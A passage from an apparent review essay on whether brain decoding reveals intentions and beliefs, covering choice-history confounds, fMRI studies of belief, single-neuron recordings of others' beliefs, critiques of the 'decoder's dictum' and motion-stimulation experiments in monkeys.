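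Experiments on monkeys make the second possibility plausible. Funahashi reviews studies in which monkeys chose freely between options that brought the same reward. Just before the signal to choose, prefrontal neurons that favoured one option fired slightly more on trials when the monkey then chose it. The extra firing seems to be a random fluctuation that strengthens the neurons' response to the signal and so biases the choice. An experimenter who decoded this fluctuation could predict the choice better than chance before the monkey had decided anything.

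Electrical recordings from people also suggest that early activity is not always specific to one choice. Jeay Bizot (2023) compared movements that participants had planned in advance, movements that a cue dictated, and spontaneous movements that they decided on at the last possible moment. Activity began to build up at least a second before the spontaneous button presses, but a classifier could not predict what people would choose until very close to the movement. This does not directly contradict the fMRI results, since each method can miss patterns that the other detects.

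### Predicting a choice from the previous choice

People are bad at choosing at random. Some repeat their last choice too often and others switch too often, and either habit makes the next choice partly predictable. Lages and Jaworska reran both tasks without a scanner to find out how predictable the choices were. One participant chose addition 14 times and subtraction 18 times, which looks balanced, but repeated the previous choice on 23 of 31 occasions. Guessing the same choice as last time would have been right 74% of the time, without any brain data.

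As a precaution, Soon and colleagues kept only the 12 of their 36 participants whose left and right presses were roughly balanced, and they gave the decoder equal numbers of each. But one press can still predict the next when the totals are equal. If a set of trials contains 50 left presses and 50 right ones, and 60 of the 100 repeat the previous press, then guessing "same as last time" is right 60% of the time, the accuracy that Soon and colleagues reported.

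In their reruns, Lages and Jaworska trained a linear classifier on nothing but each person's previous choice. It did about as well as the brain decoders had:

| Choice | Decoded from brain activity | Predicted from the previous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right button | 60% (Soon and colleagues); 57% (Bode and colleagues) | 61.6% for 12 people selected by Soon and colleagues' rule; 55.4% for 19 people without selection |
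| Add or subtract | 71% (Haynes and colleagues) | 64.1% for 11 people |

The 55.4% accuracy is not reliably above chance, so the effect for button presses depends on which participants the analysis includes. Each participant made only 32 choices, and individual accuracies ranged from 28% to 82%, so we can conclude little about any one participant.

A brain decoder can exploit this habit only if the scan contains some trace of the previous choice. It probably does, because the blood response to a button press takes many seconds to fade. Soon and colleagues could decode left from right in the motor cortex with up to 75% accuracy four to six seconds after a decision. Lages and Jaworska also cite work by Boorman and colleagues which suggests that the frontopolar cortex tracks, from trial to trial, the advantages of switching to the other option.

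A good defence of the original experiments is that a trace of the last press should be strongest soon after that press and then fade. In the data of Soon and colleagues, however, accuracy started at chance, rose in the seconds before the decision and then fell. Lages and Jaworska answer that people paced themselves and mostly left short gaps between presses. When the scans are aligned to the moment of decision, the previous press therefore tends to fall within a particular window before it, and its trace could look like a signal that rises and falls. They did not show that this happened, and they say that their results are not enough to dismiss the original findings. As a check, they recommend giving the decoder equal numbers of all four pairs of successive choices (left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right), so that the last choice no longer predicts the next.

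Without that check, it is unclear what the decoders detected. It may have been a memory of the last choice, which is not an intention. Lages and Jaworska also suggest that it may have been an intention to switch or to stay, which is a real intention but has different content from the labelled one. For example, someone who intends to switch will subtract if they have just added, and add if they have just subtracted.

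Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing the order themselves. In *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals* (Ruiz, Lee and colleagues, 2024), an arrow showed ten participants which hand they would soon imagine using to pick up a tool, and they had to wait for another cue before starting. Left and right trials came in a pseudo-random order, and the researchers checked eye movements and, in a repeat of the task, muscle activity in the arms. They report that a classifier could decode the intention before the imagined movement began. Their highest accuracies, above 80% in the premotor and posterior parietal cortex, were for distinguishing the phases of a trial, such as looking at a fixation mark and preparing to imagine, rather than left from right.

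This design has a different weakness, because the participant was looking at an arrow pointing left or right throughout the 1.5 seconds in which the intention was supposed to form. A decoder that separates the two directions may therefore be reading the arrow, or the instruction it conveyed. Haynes and colleagues avoided this by letting people choose, but that made choice history a confound. An experiment could avoid both problems by letting people choose and then balancing the pairs of successive choices.

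### Judging statements true, false or undecidable

The most relevant experiment for belief reverses this arrangement by varying the attitude and averaging over the content. In *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty*, Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2007) scanned 14 adults while they read short statements and pressed a button for "true", "false" or "undecidable". The statements covered mathematics, geography, word meanings, general facts, religion, ethics and the participant's own life. Scientific American's *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture* gives some of the mathematical statements, including a plainly true one, that (2 + 6) + 8 = 16, and a plainly false one, that 62 divides evenly by 9. The undecidable example is that 1.2 to the power of 57 equals 32,608.5153. This is true, but nobody can check it in their head, so "undecidable" describes the person's state rather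 than the statement.

Each participant completed three scans of about 100 statements each and reviewed their answers afterwards. The researchers discarded any answers that did not reflect what the person believed, then compared average activity for the three kinds of answer across all topics.

Belief produced a stronger signal than disbelief in one area, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain. Several areas showed the opposite, including the anterior insula, which also responds to tastes, pain and disgust. When people were uncertain, activity was higher in the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds to errors and conflicts, and lower in the caudate, deep inside the brain. The pattern for belief was similar for mathematical and ethical statements, which Harris and colleagues took to mean that the difference between accepting and rejecting a statement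 can be independent of its content.

That would be an important result for intentional realists such as Fodor. But people also took longer to reject statements than to accept them, 3.70 seconds on average compared with 3.26, so disbelief may just have been more work. Harris and colleagues reply that effort is unlikely to explain their results, because uncertain answers took about as long as disbelieving ones, at 3.66 seconds, and yet produced different activity. This is a fair defence of the contrast between disbelief and uncertainty, but it doesn't help with belief and disbelief, which did differ in time. Harris and colleagues also report that the ventromedial signal arose because activity fell further during disbelief than during belief, and that this area is often less active during demanding tasks, so a harder task would produce the same difference.

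The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is also active when people think about themselves. In *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief*, by Bruns, Scholz and colleagues, 27 people judged whether adjectives for character traits applied to themselves, to someone close to them or to a public figure. Thinking about themselves produced a large cluster of activity in this area. Some of Harris and colleagues' statements were about the participant, such as whether they had brown hair, so thinking about oneself may have contributed to their result. The similar result for mathematics suggests that this was not the whole explanation, but activity in this area alone is not a reliable sign of belief.

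Harris and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference in time that draws on the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. He conjectured that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. On the rival view, which psychologists call Cartesian, people first understand a statement, then assess it, and only then believe or disbelieve it. The quick "true" answers fit Spinoza's view, but they also fit a simpler explanation, suggested by Harris and colleagues' own comparison with a standard memory test. In that test, people take longer to answer that an item was not on a list than that it was, and similar frontal areas are active. Saying no may simply take longer than saying yes, whether or not the question is about belief.

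Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*, designed a task to test the two theories against each other, based on the shell game, in which a player has to work out where something is hidden. They report activity in the right inferior prefrontal cortex that supports Spinoza's extra step. The task was meant to compare thinking of a possible state of the world with believing that it is the actual one. This comparison matters more for this topic than the one between yes and no, and decoders of stories and videos cannot distinguish the two states it compares.

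### Classifying a single answer

Harris and colleagues compared averages, and a difference in averages does not show that anyone can tell from one scan whether a person accepts a particular statement. Douglas and colleagues addressed this in 2011 by comparing six classification algorithms on fMRI data from people judging statements. *Single trial decoding of belief decision making from EEG and fMRI data* (Douglas and colleagues, 2013) extended that work. This research is the nearest human counterpart to the search for a truth direction in a language model, because the classifier has to label statements on any topic as "believed" or "disbelieved".

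The later study used fMRI data from 14 people and EEG recordings from others who did the same task. The researchers first applied independent component analysis, which breaks a recording down into a sum of components that are as statistically independent as possible. Each component has a fixed spatial pattern and its own time course. For fMRI, about six components were enough. The classifier received the average activity in each when the blood response to an answer should peak.

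The researchers trained a separate classifier for each person on nine tenths of that person's trials and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every trial had been tested. Depending on the algorithm, average accuracy ranged from 80% to 91% on fMRI data and from 86% to 93% on EEG data. In the EEG data, participants answered "believe" 45.6% of the time, so a classifier that always returned "disbelieve" would have scored about 54%. These accuracies are far higher than any reported for intentions. However, the classifiers predicted which key the person pressed, and several things other than belief could have helped them do that.

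If a participant always uses one finger for "believe" and another for "disbelieve", a classifier can tell the two apart from brain activity related to the finger movement alone. Douglas and colleagues randomised which key meant what, but each classifier learned from one person's data, so this helps only if the meaning changed between trials for the same person. *Properties and temporal dynamics of choice- and action-predictive signals during item recognition* (2020), a study of memory, uses a safer design. Participants judged whether they had seen an item before and answered with a hand or an eye movement, and which movement stood for which answer differed from person to person. The researchers then looked for activity that indicated the judgement across people, so that no particular movement could reveal it.

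A classifier could also do well on this task by detecting only how soon a person finished thinking. In the EEG data, the most informative moment came 578 milliseconds earlier for belief than for disbelief. In Harris and colleagues' experiment, people answered "true" 440 milliseconds sooner than "false".

The way Douglas and colleagues divided the fMRI trials may also have inflated the scores. People sometimes answered so fast that two statements fell within a single scanner image, so the researchers kept only trials that belonged to a run of two or more with the same answer. They then assigned trials to training and test sets at random, so many test trials must have had a neighbour in the training set with the same answer, recorded a few seconds earlier or later. Because the blood response is slow, scans of neighbouring trials look alike whatever the person is thinking. Testing on whole scanning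 sessions left out of training would have removed this advantage.

The classifier may also have relied on signs of emotion or effort. One component that helped it included the amygdala, which the original comparison of averages had not picked out. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this component may reflect emotion, personal memories or the effort a decision took. If false statements are mildly unpleasant, as Harris and colleagues speculate, a classifier could identify disbelief by detecting that reaction.

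The classifiers may still have detected belief, and some of the alternative explanations are easy to test. Douglas and colleagues pooled all the topics, but one could instead train a classifier on mathematical and geographical statements and test it on ethical ones. One could also ask people "Is this false?" on half the trials, so that they answer "yes" when they disbelieve a statement. A classifier that passed both tests would be much better evidence for a general state of acceptance.

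Even that classifier would detect a passing judgement rather than a long-standing belief. Participants still believed that 2 + 6 + 8 is 16 during the geography trials, when the classifier would have had no judgement about that sum to detect.

### What one person thinks another believes

Neuroscientists have studied beliefs about other people's beliefs more thoroughly than beliefs themselves. This is partly because an experimenter can make up a character, tell a participant what the character has seen, and so control what the participant thinks the character believes.

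Imaging studies have identified several brain areas that become active when people think about other minds. The best known is the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), above and behind the ear. Koster-Hale and colleagues (2013) reported that activity patterns in the right TPJ differ between stories in which someone harms another person on purpose and stories in which the harm is accidental. Koster-Hale, Richardson and colleagues (2017) later found that patterns in the right TPJ carried information about whether a character's belief was justified, and that patterns in both the left and right TPJ carried information about which sense the character's knowledge came from. Patterns in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex indicated whether the resulting emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

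The clearest results come from recordings of single neurons. In *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021) recorded from 212 neurons in the upper frontal cortex of 11 patients. The patients listened to very short stories while awake during surgery to implant electrodes for tremor and other movement disorders. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In a matching story, you photograph the jar before you move it, and the question is where the jar is in the picture. The correct answer to both questions is the table, where the jar no longer is, but only the first question is about what someone believes.

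Of the 212 neurons, 42 distinguished questions about beliefs from questions about physical things, with a combined accuracy of 83%. Another comparison used stories in which Tom's belief was true, because you opened the jar after Tom left but did not move it. In this comparison, 49 neurons distinguished true beliefs from false ones, with a combined accuracy of 78%. About five neurons would pass the statistical test by chance.

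Jamali and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The same neurons could not be used to decode whether a physical record, such as a photograph, was still accurate (accuracy was 50%, or chance), so they were not responding to just any mismatch between past and present. In another version of the story, Tom watches through the window while you move the jar, so his belief about where it is is true. The decoder was as accurate on these stories as on the standard ones, at 77%. Accuracy also depended on whether the patient had understood the story, at 72% on trials that patients answered correctly and 56% on trials they got wrong.

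The neurons also carried some information about the content of beliefs. A decoder could tell what sort of thing the belief concerned, such as food, animals or containers, with 64% accuracy, where chance was 50%. On 36% of trials, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, it got four features right at once: whether the question was about a belief, whether that belief was false, whether it concerned an object's location or its identity, and what sort of object it was.

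All of this is information in the patient's brain about what Tom believes, which is different from the patient believing it. A patient who has followed the first story believes that the jar is in the cupboard and that Tom believes it is on the table. The second belief contains "the jar is on the table", but the patient does not accept that claim. If asked to fetch the jar, the patient would go to the cupboard, and would use what they know about Tom only to predict where he will look. A decoder that found "jar" and "table" in the patient's brain activity would have found the content of Tom's belief, which the patient does not share.

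The comparison between true and false beliefs shows the difference especially clearly. Tom thinks the jar is on the table whether you moved it or only opened it. His state of mind is the same in both stories, but he is right in only one of them, and he cannot know which. So a recording from Tom's own brain could not be expected to show whether his belief is true, which is the feature that Jamali and colleagues decoded with 78% accuracy.

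To act sensibly, people have to keep what they know separate from what others know. Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*, gave participants some information that others also had and some that was private. Participants needed the private information for their own choices but had to ignore it when predicting what someone else would do. The medial frontal cortex appeared to be important for using the private information flexibly. Researchers looking for a language model's beliefs have to separate them from the beliefs of characters in a story, which the model can also track.

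Jamali and colleagues tested whether the neurons they recorded distinguish a person's own beliefs from other people's. They recorded from another 112 neurons in four more patients, who also judged beliefs of their own as true or false. The neurons that distinguished true from false beliefs in other people performed at chance (49%) when the belief was the patient's own. A largely separate set of 31 neurons distinguished the patient's own true beliefs from false ones. But nobody can hold a false belief while knowing it to be false, so the patients had to imagine having one. These 31 neurons therefore responded to imagined beliefs, and the experiment did not test whether any neuron indicated what a patient actually believed.

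## Why successful decoding does not show representation

Haxby and colleagues used the word "representations" in the title of their study of faces, houses and chairs, on the evidence that different kinds of picture produced reliably different patterns of brain activity. Many researchers make the same inference. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call it the decoder's dictum: if someone can decode information from patterns of neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false.

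A representation here means an inner state that carries information and plays its role in the system because of that information. A belief that there is milk in the fridge would have to meet at least this standard. A locust's signals about the position of its wings apparently don't meet it.

### The argument for the dictum

Researchers seldom explain why the dictum should hold, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed the reasoning behind it:

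1. If a classifier can tell two experimental conditions apart from the activity they produce, the activity contains information about the conditions.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, some procedure must be able to recover it from the pattern. Otherwise the pattern would not be a code.
3. A representation is a state that carries information in a format that the rest of the system can use.
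4. A linear classifier resembles the brain's own way of reading its signals closely enough that the brain can use whatever the classifier extracts.
5. Successful linear decoding is therefore good evidence that the pattern represents the decoded information.

The eye's output contains all the information about a scene that the visual system will ever have, including whether the animal in view is a cat or a dog. But no simple combination of those signals separates cats from dogs, so later brain areas have to convert them into a different format before the viewer can act on the difference.

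If a code must be decodable, then whatever is represented can be decoded. The dictum requires the reverse inference, from decoding to representation, and the comparison between classifiers and brains has to support it. That comparison has some appeal because a neuron, roughly speaking, computes a weighted sum of its inputs, just as a linear decoder does. Some neuroscientists even define information as "explicit" in an area if a weighted sum of the area's activity is enough to recover it.

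Nobody defends the dictum for every kind of classifier. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear classifier could identify cats from the output of the eye by doing the processing that later brain areas do. Researchers prefer linear classifiers because they expect them to be too weak to do this. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy": training finds whatever weighted combination of the activity separates the labels, whether or not the brain uses it. A neuron could compute such a weighted sum, but that doesn't show that any neuron computes the one the classifier found.

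Engineers who build decoders to control a robotic arm choose whichever decoder moves the arm best and draw no conclusions about how the brain codes movement. Ritchie and colleagues think that neuroscientists who use decoding usually have no better grounds for drawing conclusions about how the brain codes information.

### Cases from the visual system

Vision is the fairest test of the dictum because single-cell recordings have already established what many visual areas code. Cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, respond to edges at particular angles. Cells that respond most strongly to the same angle sit together in small columns. A linear classifier can identify the tilt of a striped pattern from an fMRI scan of V1, so here the decoding result agrees with the single-cell recordings.

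fMRI voxels are too coarse to resolve the orientation columns in V1, and in 2017 researchers still disagreed about why a classifier can decode the tilt of stripes from them. Ritchie and colleagues list three explanations. A voxel may contain slightly more cells that prefer one orientation than cells that prefer another. The map of the visual field in V1 may favour lines that point towards the centre of gaze. Or the classifier may rely on activity produced by the edges of the stimulus, rather than by the stripes inside it. If either of the last two explanations is right, the classifier decodes the tilt without relying on the columns. V1 does represent orientation, but we know this from other evidence.

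Motion can be decoded more accurately from V1 than from V5 (also called MT), even though V5 is the area that specialises in motion. Most cells in V5 respond to movement in a particular direction, whereas fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion, and V1 has no columns for its direction. Yet Ritchie and colleagues report that when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI scans, their classifier was right 86% of the time in V1 and only 65% in V5. The likely reason, found in later work, is that the direction of motion biases responses in V1 and its neighbours, but not in V5, in a way that a classifier can detect. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference, since the two areas may be organised differently. Their result rules out repairing the dictum by trusting decoding only in the area where accuracy is highest.

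A failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that the information is absent. In *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared fMRI scans with recordings from single neurons in patches of monkey cortex that respond to faces. Both methods revealed the angle from which the monkey saw a face. The neurons in the patches furthest forward also carried a lot of information about whose face it was, but the researchers could not recover any of it from the scans. Their explanation is that neurons that respond to the same identity cluster only weakly, so their signals largely disappear in a voxel's average.

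Decoding face identity has sometimes worked better with scans of people. Kriegeskorte, Formisano and colleagues (2007) found distinct patterns for individual faces in the front part of the temporal lobe, though not in the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces in general. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports decoding identity in that area as well. Whether identity can be decoded from a scan thus seems to depend on the faces, the species and the scanning method, as well as on what information the neurons carry.

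Researchers have also decoded information from V1 without applying the dictum. When people saw objects away from the centre of gaze, a classifier could decode the objects' shape from the part of V1 that handles the centre, where no object had appeared. The researchers concluded that later areas send signals back to V1, not that V1 represents the shapes of objects.

### Predicting one code from another

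A model can successfully predict brain activity even when the brain uses a quite different scheme to represent meaning, provided that the two schemes are systematically related. Mitchell and colleagues could predict the scan for a new noun from the verbs it occurs with, but this does not show that the brain stores the meaning of "celery" as a combination of eating, pushing and so on.

A simulation demonstrates this, using the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli. The imaginary brain stored each number in binary, as 17 ones and zeros that stood in for the activity of 17 voxels. The model described each number by its five decimal digits. The researchers fitted a linear regression to predict the binary pattern from the digits on 90% of the numbers, then tested it on the rest. On average, the predicted pattern was closer to the correct number's pattern than to those of about 70% of the test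 numbers, compared with 50% for guessing.

The prediction works because the codes describe the same quantities. The largest binary place is worth 65,536, so it holds a one for every number in the range whose five-digit decimal form starts with 7, 8 or 9, and a zero for every number whose form starts with 0 to 5. That place therefore helps predict the first decimal digit, even though no part of the binary code stands for a digit such as 7.

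Mitchell and colleagues' model scored a similar 72% when it ranked candidate nouns. The two figures are close by coincidence, but they show that a model can score this well with the wrong features. Mitchell and colleagues' result is evidence that the brain's patterns are not an arbitrary list, but it doesn't identify the features the brain itself uses. For the same reason, success in decoding sentences from brain scans is not evidence that the brain stores sentences, which Fodor's theory requires.

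### Differences that cancel in averages but not in accuracies

A classifier can also succeed because the conditions differ in a way the experimenter did not intend. In *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013) showed that decoding is more vulnerable to such differences than the older method of comparing average activity.

Suppose twenty people are scanned while applying one of two rules on each trial. Ten find rule 1 harder, and the other ten find rule 2 harder by the same amount. Averaged over the group, the rules are equally hard, and activity that reflects difficulty cancels out. But a decoding study usually trains a separate classifier for each person, and each classifier can learn to associate more effort with whichever rule that person finds harder. If each is right 60% of the time, the group average is also 60%, because accuracies above chance do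 not cancel.

In Todd and colleagues' data from an experiment of this kind, a classifier could apparently decode the rule a person was using, but the result disappeared when they controlled for differences in reaction time between the rules. The classifier might have been detecting differences in difficulty. But if using a particular rule slows a person down, controlling for reaction time could also have removed some of the real signal. We cannot tell from the data which explanation is right, and Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, describe this kind of uncertainty about the source of decoded information as a fundamental limitation of the method.

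The same goes for Douglas and colleagues' classifiers of belief. Each person would have to take as long to accept statements as to reject them, and matching only the average times across people would not be enough.

Todd and colleagues, quoted in Discover magazine, accept that activity in a brain area predicts behaviour. They object only to the further claim that the area represents a particular kind of information.

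### Which label is the brain's?

Even without such a confound, an experimenter has to choose the labels. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard imagine a neuroscientist who trains a classifier to tell from brain scans whether people are looking at living or non-living things. She dies before publishing, and a colleague finds the pictures and scans without the labels. The colleague notices that each picture shows either a small thing or a large thing, and trains a new classifier on that distinction. By chance, all the small things in the set are living and all the large things are non-living. The second classifier therefore sorts the scans exactly as the first did, and its success gives no reason to think the patterns represent "small" rather than "living".

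Other researchers later found that activity in the area Haxby and colleagues studied also varies with the size of the real object, and with whether it is an animal. The pattern for a bottle might therefore reflect that it is a bottle, that it is smaller than a person, or that it is inanimate.

A further experiment with elephants and teaspoons would separate life from size. Gessell and colleagues answer that some other category might still fit the new data equally well. They compare the problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but no number of further sightings excludes "undetached rabbit parts". This is correct, but it is a weak objection to decoding in particular, because any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis. In practice, an experiment needs to exclude the plausible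 rivals. Studies of belief have many, because a statement that someone believes also tends to be familiar, easy to process and pleasant to agree with.

Gessell and colleagues' next challenge is that any account of belief has to allow for error, but a classifier's output does not show whether the brain has made one. Suppose the classifier for living things labels the scan of someone looking at a cow "non-living". If the pattern represents life, the brain may have misrepresented the cow. If it represents size, the brain has correctly registered that the cow is large. It is also possible that the brain made no mistake and the classifier mislabeled the scan.

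One way to make progress is to study trials on which people themselves make mistakes. Gessell and colleagues are doubtful, because people also make errors when they are tired or press the wrong button. But different kinds of error can produce different patterns of brain activity. In an experiment with a difficult matching task, activity on some error trials first reflected the stimulus on the screen and then shifted towards the one the person mistakenly reported. This shift occurred only when the error concerned the stimulus. That is much better evidence of misrepresentation than a misclassified cow, because it connects the pattern with what the person took the stimulus to be.

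A classifier with two labels also has to assign one of them to every input. Gessell and colleagues describe one that has learned to separate cats from dogs by their friendliness. It confidently labels a teddy bear "dog" but gives an uncertain result for a rabbit, although a rabbit is far more like either animal than a teddy bear is. An uncertain result may mean that the input resembles both categories or neither. In a memory experiment, it could come from someone who recalled two words at once or from someone who recalled nothing. Adding a neutral category helps, but the experimenter then has to work out what the classifier treats as neutral. A classifier trained only on believed and disbelieved statements has the same defect, since it would assign one of those labels to a statement the person has no opinion about.

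Their last challenge generalizes the lesson of the monkeys' faces. A classifier can miss information that is present because the experimenter chose the wrong pictures, the code is not linear, or the scanner is too coarse. For example, two intermingled groups of neurons with opposite preferences could leave a voxel's average activity unchanged.

### Perfect decoding of a label that nothing uses

All these cases leave some doubt about what the decoder has detected. An artificial example with two units removes the doubt and still separates decoding from use. Let y be a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let n be random noise, independent of the label, with a normal distribution, a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The activities of the units are

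A = y + 3n
B = n

A decoder that sees only A does best to guess +1 when A is positive and −1 when it is negative. It is right about 63% of the time, because the noise in A is three times the size of the signal. A decoder that sees only B is at chance. But a linear decoder that sees both can subtract the noise:

A − 3B = y + 3n − 3n = y

It is right every time.

Now suppose that the rest of the system receives input only from B. Reversing every label while leaving the noise alone would not change how the rest of the system behaves, but the decoder would still be perfect. The decoder's accuracy shows what an observer with access to both units can work out, and no part of this system has that access.

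The decoder's weights also don't show where the information is. B's weight of −3 is larger in magnitude than A's weight of 1, but B carries no information about the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against this mistake with a similar example, in which one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second from the first. A surgeon who used its weights to locate the brain signal might cut in the wrong place.

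Haufe and colleagues distinguish a decoder's weights, which say how to extract a signal, from the activation pattern, which says how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. For a linear decoder with weights w, the pattern is

a = Σw / var(s)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the measurements, and var(s) is the variance of the decoder's output. In the example, A has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, B has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 3. The decoder's output is the label, whose variance is 1. So

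entry for A: 10 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = 1
entry for B: 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only A contains the signal. Researchers now routinely use the conversion. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings*, for example, uses it to estimate which parts of the cortex contributed to decoding.

The problem may be less common in practice than the example suggests. In simulations based on recordings from the surface of the brain, measurements that carried no signal seldom received large weights. But even a correct pattern does not show that the system uses the signal. The pattern is (1, 0) whether the rest of the system reads B alone, A alone or A − 3B. The pattern also does not show which units matter to a system that does use the signal. If a later stage computes A − 3B, fixing B at zero cuts its accuracy from 100% to 63%,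 although B carries no information about the label.

### Does linear decoding at least show that information is usable?

Defenders of decoding can accept all this and make a more modest claim. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say that linear decodability reveals information in a format that a neuron could read in a single step, if it received input from enough of the pattern. This claim is considerably weaker than the one in an earlier paper Kriegeskorte co-wrote, which defined decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". It is still useful because it distinguishes the output of the eye, where signals for cats and dogs are too mixed for a linear decoder to separate, from later areas where they may be separable.

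A decoder can succeed without showing even that a brain area separates two categories. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a linear decoder could learn to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog using activity in the eye, because any two images produce different activity there. It could probably do the same for a larger set of photographs if it were trained and tested on the same ones. Only success with photographs of new cats and dogs suggests that the area separates the categories.

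The condition about input also matters. A neuron connected to both A and B could read the label in the two-unit example perfectly, but the system contains no such neuron. In the brain, most neurons connect to only a small fraction of the others, so a weighted sum over a whole area may not match the input to any cell. Real neurons can also perform some nonlinear operations, so they may be able to use information that a linear decoder misses. Linear decoding can therefore overestimate or underestimate what the brain can read.

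The reply is weakest for fMRI, because neurons do not receive voxels as input. A classifier can detect tilt from a slight bias in blood oxygen even if no cell could recover the tilt from the pulses it receives. The reply is much stronger for recordings such as those of Jamali and colleagues, where the decoder combines the activity of individual neurons.

De Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) argue in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that activity can be informative to an experimenter without being informative to the rest of the cortex. One test they discuss is whether decoding succeeds on the same trials as the person does. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) applied this test by scanning people while they judged the shapes of objects. They could decode the category of shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital complex, a later area involved in recognising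 objects. In the later area, decoding worked on trials that people got right and failed on trials they got wrong. In the early areas, decoding did not depend on whether the answer was right.

This suggests that only the information in the later area guided people's answers, but it does not prove that the early information went unused. Signals from the eyes reach the later area through the early ones. If errors arose because the later area processed those signals incorrectly, decoding from the early areas would work equally well on right and wrong trials, even though every correct answer depended on those areas. The experiment does show that a person can fail to identify a shape even when information about it can be decoded from their brain activity.

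A close match between decoded information and behaviour would not prove that the brain uses that information either. Activity in V1 can predict whether a person is experiencing a visual illusion, but Ritchie and colleagues attribute this to V1's influence on later processing, which determines the report. An area may carry information that varies with the information a person uses, even if the brain reads the latter from somewhere else. Ritchie and colleagues place more hope in models that use the arrangement of activity patterns to predict detailed features of behaviour, such as slower responses to items near a classifier's boundary.

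### Information carried, usable and used

Part of the disagreement is about the word "representation". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three senses of the word.

In the most permissive sense, a state represents anything it carries information about, so heart rate represents excitement, and units A and B together represent the label. Many computer scientists use the word this way when they call the activity of a network's inner layers a representation of its input. But this sense leaves no room for misrepresentation. Someone who puts on glasses that shift the visual world to one side will reach for a cup and miss. Their visual system still carries as much information about the cup's position as before, so in this sense it does not misrepresent that position.

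A stricter sense of representation requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format that the system could use. Researchers typically test for this with linear decoding. The result depends on their assumptions about the system's goals and which formats it can use, but these assumptions also make it possible to say that the system misrepresents something. If the face area's task is to detect people, it misrepresents an electrical socket when it responds to the socket as it would to a face. Whether A and B represent the label in this sense depends on whether we count a hypothetical later unit that could receive both.

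In the strictest sense, representation requires the system to use the information, so that the state affects other parts of the system or behaviour. If the rest of the system uses only B, the label is not represented in this sense. Ritchie and colleagues define representation this way, and the decoder's dictum infers it from evidence that usually establishes representation only in the permissive sense.

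Baker and colleagues do not claim that one sense of "representation" is correct. Someone building a brain-controlled cursor needs information that is present and readable, whether or not the brain uses it. But intentional realists need states that the system uses, and Dennett requires the same of inner representations.

The most direct way to find out whether a system uses some information is to change the activity that carries it and observe the effect. But even a clear effect may not show what the activity represents. For example, physiologists have identified brain activity that frogs use to catch prey, and frogs reportedly respond the same way to cardboard cut-outs that move like worms. Researchers still disagree about what that activity represents.

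## Experiments that stimulate or silence parts of brains

### Shifting a monkey's judgement of motion

More than 90% of the neurons in area V5 of a monkey's brain respond selectively to one direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons mostly share the same preferred direction. A small electric current can therefore activate a group of cells that all signal, say, upward motion. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome used such currents to test whether monkeys rely on these cells to judge which way something is moving. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes this experiment and the ones that led up to it.

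The monkeys watched a patch of dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest jumped about at random. After a second or two, the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights, and it got a drink if it was right.

The researchers had already recorded from V5 during this task. They calculated how often an observer would be right by comparing one neuron's pulse count with that of an imaginary neuron that preferred the opposite direction. With one typical neuron, the observer would be right 82% of the time when 4.4% of the dots moved together. On the same trials, the monkey was right that often only when 6.1% of the dots moved together. V5 therefore carried enough information for the task, but the monkey might have been using signals from elsewhere in the brain.

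In the stimulation experiment, the researchers passed 10 microamps through the electrode on a random half of the trials, for as long as the dots were visible. Let c be the percentage of dots moving together, counted as positive in the cells' preferred direction and negative in the opposite one, and let P(c) be the probability that the monkey chooses the preferred direction without any current. With the current on, the probability was roughly

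P(c + s)

where s is the amount of extra motion that the current was worth. In one experiment s was 7.7, and in another it was 20.1. If the cells in the second experiment preferred upward motion, then the monkey judged a patch with 20% of its dots moving down much as it would normally judge a patch with no overall motion.

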